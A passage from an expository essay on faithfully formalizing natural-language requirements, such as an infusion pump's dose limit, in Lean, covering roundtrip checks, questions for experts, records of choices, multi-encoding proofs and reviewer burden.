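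Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add an automatic check. Their system formalizes a rule, translates the result into English, formalizes that English, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The two versions matched for 45 to 67 per cent of rules, depending on the language model and the area of law. Automatic repairs raised this to 79 to 95 per cent. Results were best when one company's model diagnosed the errors of another's. Even so, a separate language model judged that about 16 per cent of the rules with matching versions had departed from their original meaning.

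The pump's dose limit would pass this check, because "the dose divided by the weight" translates back into D/w. The system also gives every translation step the same list of formal terms, which fixes the type of each quantity, so the comparison can't reveal choices built into the list. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the system's output in medical devices, even when it passes, unless a qualified expert in formal methods reviews it independently.

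### Questions for the experts

Once somebody has found two readings, a solver can often supply a case in which they give different verdicts, for the experts to decide. The four choices lead to questions such as these:

- Ten doses have brought the pump's running total to 0.9999999999999999 mg. Should it give another?
- The drug level is above the limit for 25 minutes after each injection, and back below it before the next. Is that acceptable?
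- Nobody has entered the patient's weight. May the pump give 50 mg?
- Do you know how common each clearance rate is among patients, or only that every rate lies between 0.1 and 1 per hour?

The question about clearance rates asks what the experts know, so a single patient's case can't replace it.

Twenty questions are enough to settle twenty yes-or-no choices, but a choice with more than two options can take several. If a clinician says that a 50 mg dose is unacceptable without a weight, that rules out D/w ≤ L but leaves both "D ≤ L·w" and "w > 0 and D ≤ L·w". The two differ only when the weight is missing and the dose is 0. Under the second, a pump that is correctly waiting for the nurse violates the requirement.

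*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) combines language models with tools that could help produce such questions. These include fuzz testing, which tries many varied inputs, and active learning, in which a program chooses the questions whose answers will be most informative. The method also checks for clauses of the original text that the formal version leaves out.

### A written record of choices

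An expert's answer is easy to lose, because D ≤ L * w looks the same whether or not anybody considered a missing weight. A written record keeps the reasoning with the model. An entry for this choice might read:

- Source: "The dose per kilogram never exceeds the limit."
- Options: D/w ≤ L; D ≤ L·w; w > 0 and D ≤ L·w.
- Selected: D ≤ L·w.
- Reason: the clinicians want the pump to give nothing until somebody enters a weight.
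- Test: the definition rejects 50 mg at a weight of 0.

The record can cover any of the four choices, but only if somebody has noticed it. Lean doesn't check the prose, so an entry can go out of date. The test theorem at the end connects the entry to something Lean does check.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives an example that shows why the context is worth keeping. A statement was meant to cover both real and complex vector spaces, but its formal version covers only complex ones. The statement alone doesn't define its symbols, and in such cases both language models and human annotators can mislabel translations. Later theorems that rely on the restricted version inherit the restriction. The paper therefore proposes an evaluation method that uses the surrounding text and requires links between phrases in the source and phrases in the formal version.

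Ammann wants ARIA's infrastructure to preserve the history of a model, including branches its developers abandoned. A reviewer could then see which encodings the developers had rejected.

Software can also introduce encoding choices that nobody records. If a translator mistypes a name, Lean can treat it as a new variable and add it to the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends turning off this automatic handling of undeclared symbols so that the typo causes an error instead.

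### Proving the result under several encodings

If a theorem holds under every encoding on a list, nobody has to choose between them. To check this, a prover attempts the theorem under each encoding and returns a verdict for each. The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, two kinds of number, two kinds of time, three treatments of a missing weight and four descriptions of the clearance rate give 48 versions of the pump's requirement.

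Proving a strong version of a claim often proves other versions too. A proof that the pump is safe for every clearance rate in the range covers every probability distribution on that range, and a proof that it is safe at every instant covers every schedule of readings. If the dose D, weight w and limit L are never negative, D ≤ L·w implies D/w ≤ L in Mathlib, even when w is 0, because Mathlib defines D/0 as 0.

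This last implication can fail in floating point. When the dose and the weight are both 0, D ≤ L·w is true, but 0/0 is NaN, so the comparison with L fails. In general, neither the real-number version of a theorem nor the floating-point version implies the other, so a proof also needs a rounding bound. For the timing of events, digitization can sometimes let one proof cover both continuous and discrete time.

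Conflicting verdicts are also useful. Suppose the clinicians would accept up to a 20 per cent chance that the drug level exceeds 5 mg. At an infusion rate of 1 mg per hour, the pump passes if the clearance rate is assumed to be uniformly distributed (11 per cent) and fails if the final amount is assumed to be (56 per cent). The pharmacologists then know they need data on how clearance rates vary among patients.

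### The pump's requirement with its choices stated

The original requirement was "The dose per kilogram never exceeds the limit, the drug level stays safe, and expected harm is below a bound." Here is one way to write it out, with the reason for each line.

| Line | Requirement | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dose D is the total amount given since the treatment began. | Meaning of "dose" |
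| 2 | D, the recorded weight w, the limit L and the drug level A are real numbers. | Kind of number |
| 3 | The program tracks D in double precision, with an error of at most r. | Kind of number |
| 4 | Time is a real number, so "at all times" includes the moments between the controller's readings. | Kind of time |
| 5 | From every state that the model can reach, time can continue to the end of the treatment. | Kind of time |
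| 6 | The software records a missing weight as 0. | Undefined values |
| 7 | D ≤ L·w at all times. | Original clause on the dose |
| 8 | A is at most the upper end of the safe range at all times. | Original clause on the drug level |
| 9 | The patient's clearance rate is any value from 0.1 to 1 per hour, fixed before the treatment. | Probability |
| 10 | A nurse answers each alarm within m minutes, and the delay may depend on earlier events. | Probability |
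| 11 | Sensor errors follow a known probability distribution, with total probability 1. | Probability |
| 12 | Harm is a measurable quantity between 0 and 100. | Probability |
| 13 | For every clearance rate and every way the nurses may respond, expected harm is below the bound. | Original clause on harm |

Three clauses totaling 20 words have become 13 lines totaling about 170. Ten of the lines are new: four about probability, two about numbers, two about time, one about undefined values, and one about the meaning of "dose". The original clauses have changed too. The clause on the dose no longer contains a division, and the clause on harm now specifies which unknowns come before the average.

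Lines 1 and 8 deal with questions outside the four choices. Line 1 was necessary because "the dose" could also mean a single injection or the amount given in a day. Line 8 includes only the upper limit of the safe range because a patient who starts with no drug is below any positive lower limit. If the clinicians also want a minimum level, they have to say when it begins to apply.

The 13 lines still leave open what the limit means after the recorded weight is corrected. Suppose the limit is 0.1 mg per kilogram, the recorded weight is 80 kg, and the pump has given 7 mg, which is within the limit of 8 mg. The nurse then corrects the weight to 60 kg. The limit falls to 6 mg, and the pump has violated line 7 without giving any more of the drug. No controller can undo that, so the clinicians have to decide how the limit should apply.

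### Longer statements and tired reviewers

The new lines require more proofs. Line 3 needs a bound on the rounding error, and the program has to stop early enough to allow for that error. Line 5 needs a proof that the controller can't keep acting without time passing, and line 12 needs a proof that harm is measurable. AI systems can do much of this work, but people still have to read the 13 lines.

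Automatic warnings give reviewers more to read. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports a test in which GPT-5.2 looked for mismatches between informal problems and their Lean versions. It found 91 per cent of the known mismatches, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. At those rates, reviewers would have to read about 380 warnings to find 91 of every 100 mismatches, and they may start to skim because about three in four warnings are false.

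A manufacturer could find out whether its reviewers are skimming by planting errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* tests an automatic check this way, using 120 rules with a deliberate error, such as "patient record" where the source names a narrower item, and 610 unaltered rules. The same test with human reviewers would show how many errors they miss and how often they object to correct text.

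Sharing definitions also reduces how much reviewers have to read. Most of the ten added lines describe the pump, the patient and the ward, so a hundred requirements for the same pump could use one copy of those lines, which reviewers would read once. But each requirement would again look as simple as the original sentence, with its choices inside definitions that readers have to look up, and a mistake in one shared line could affect all hundred theorems.
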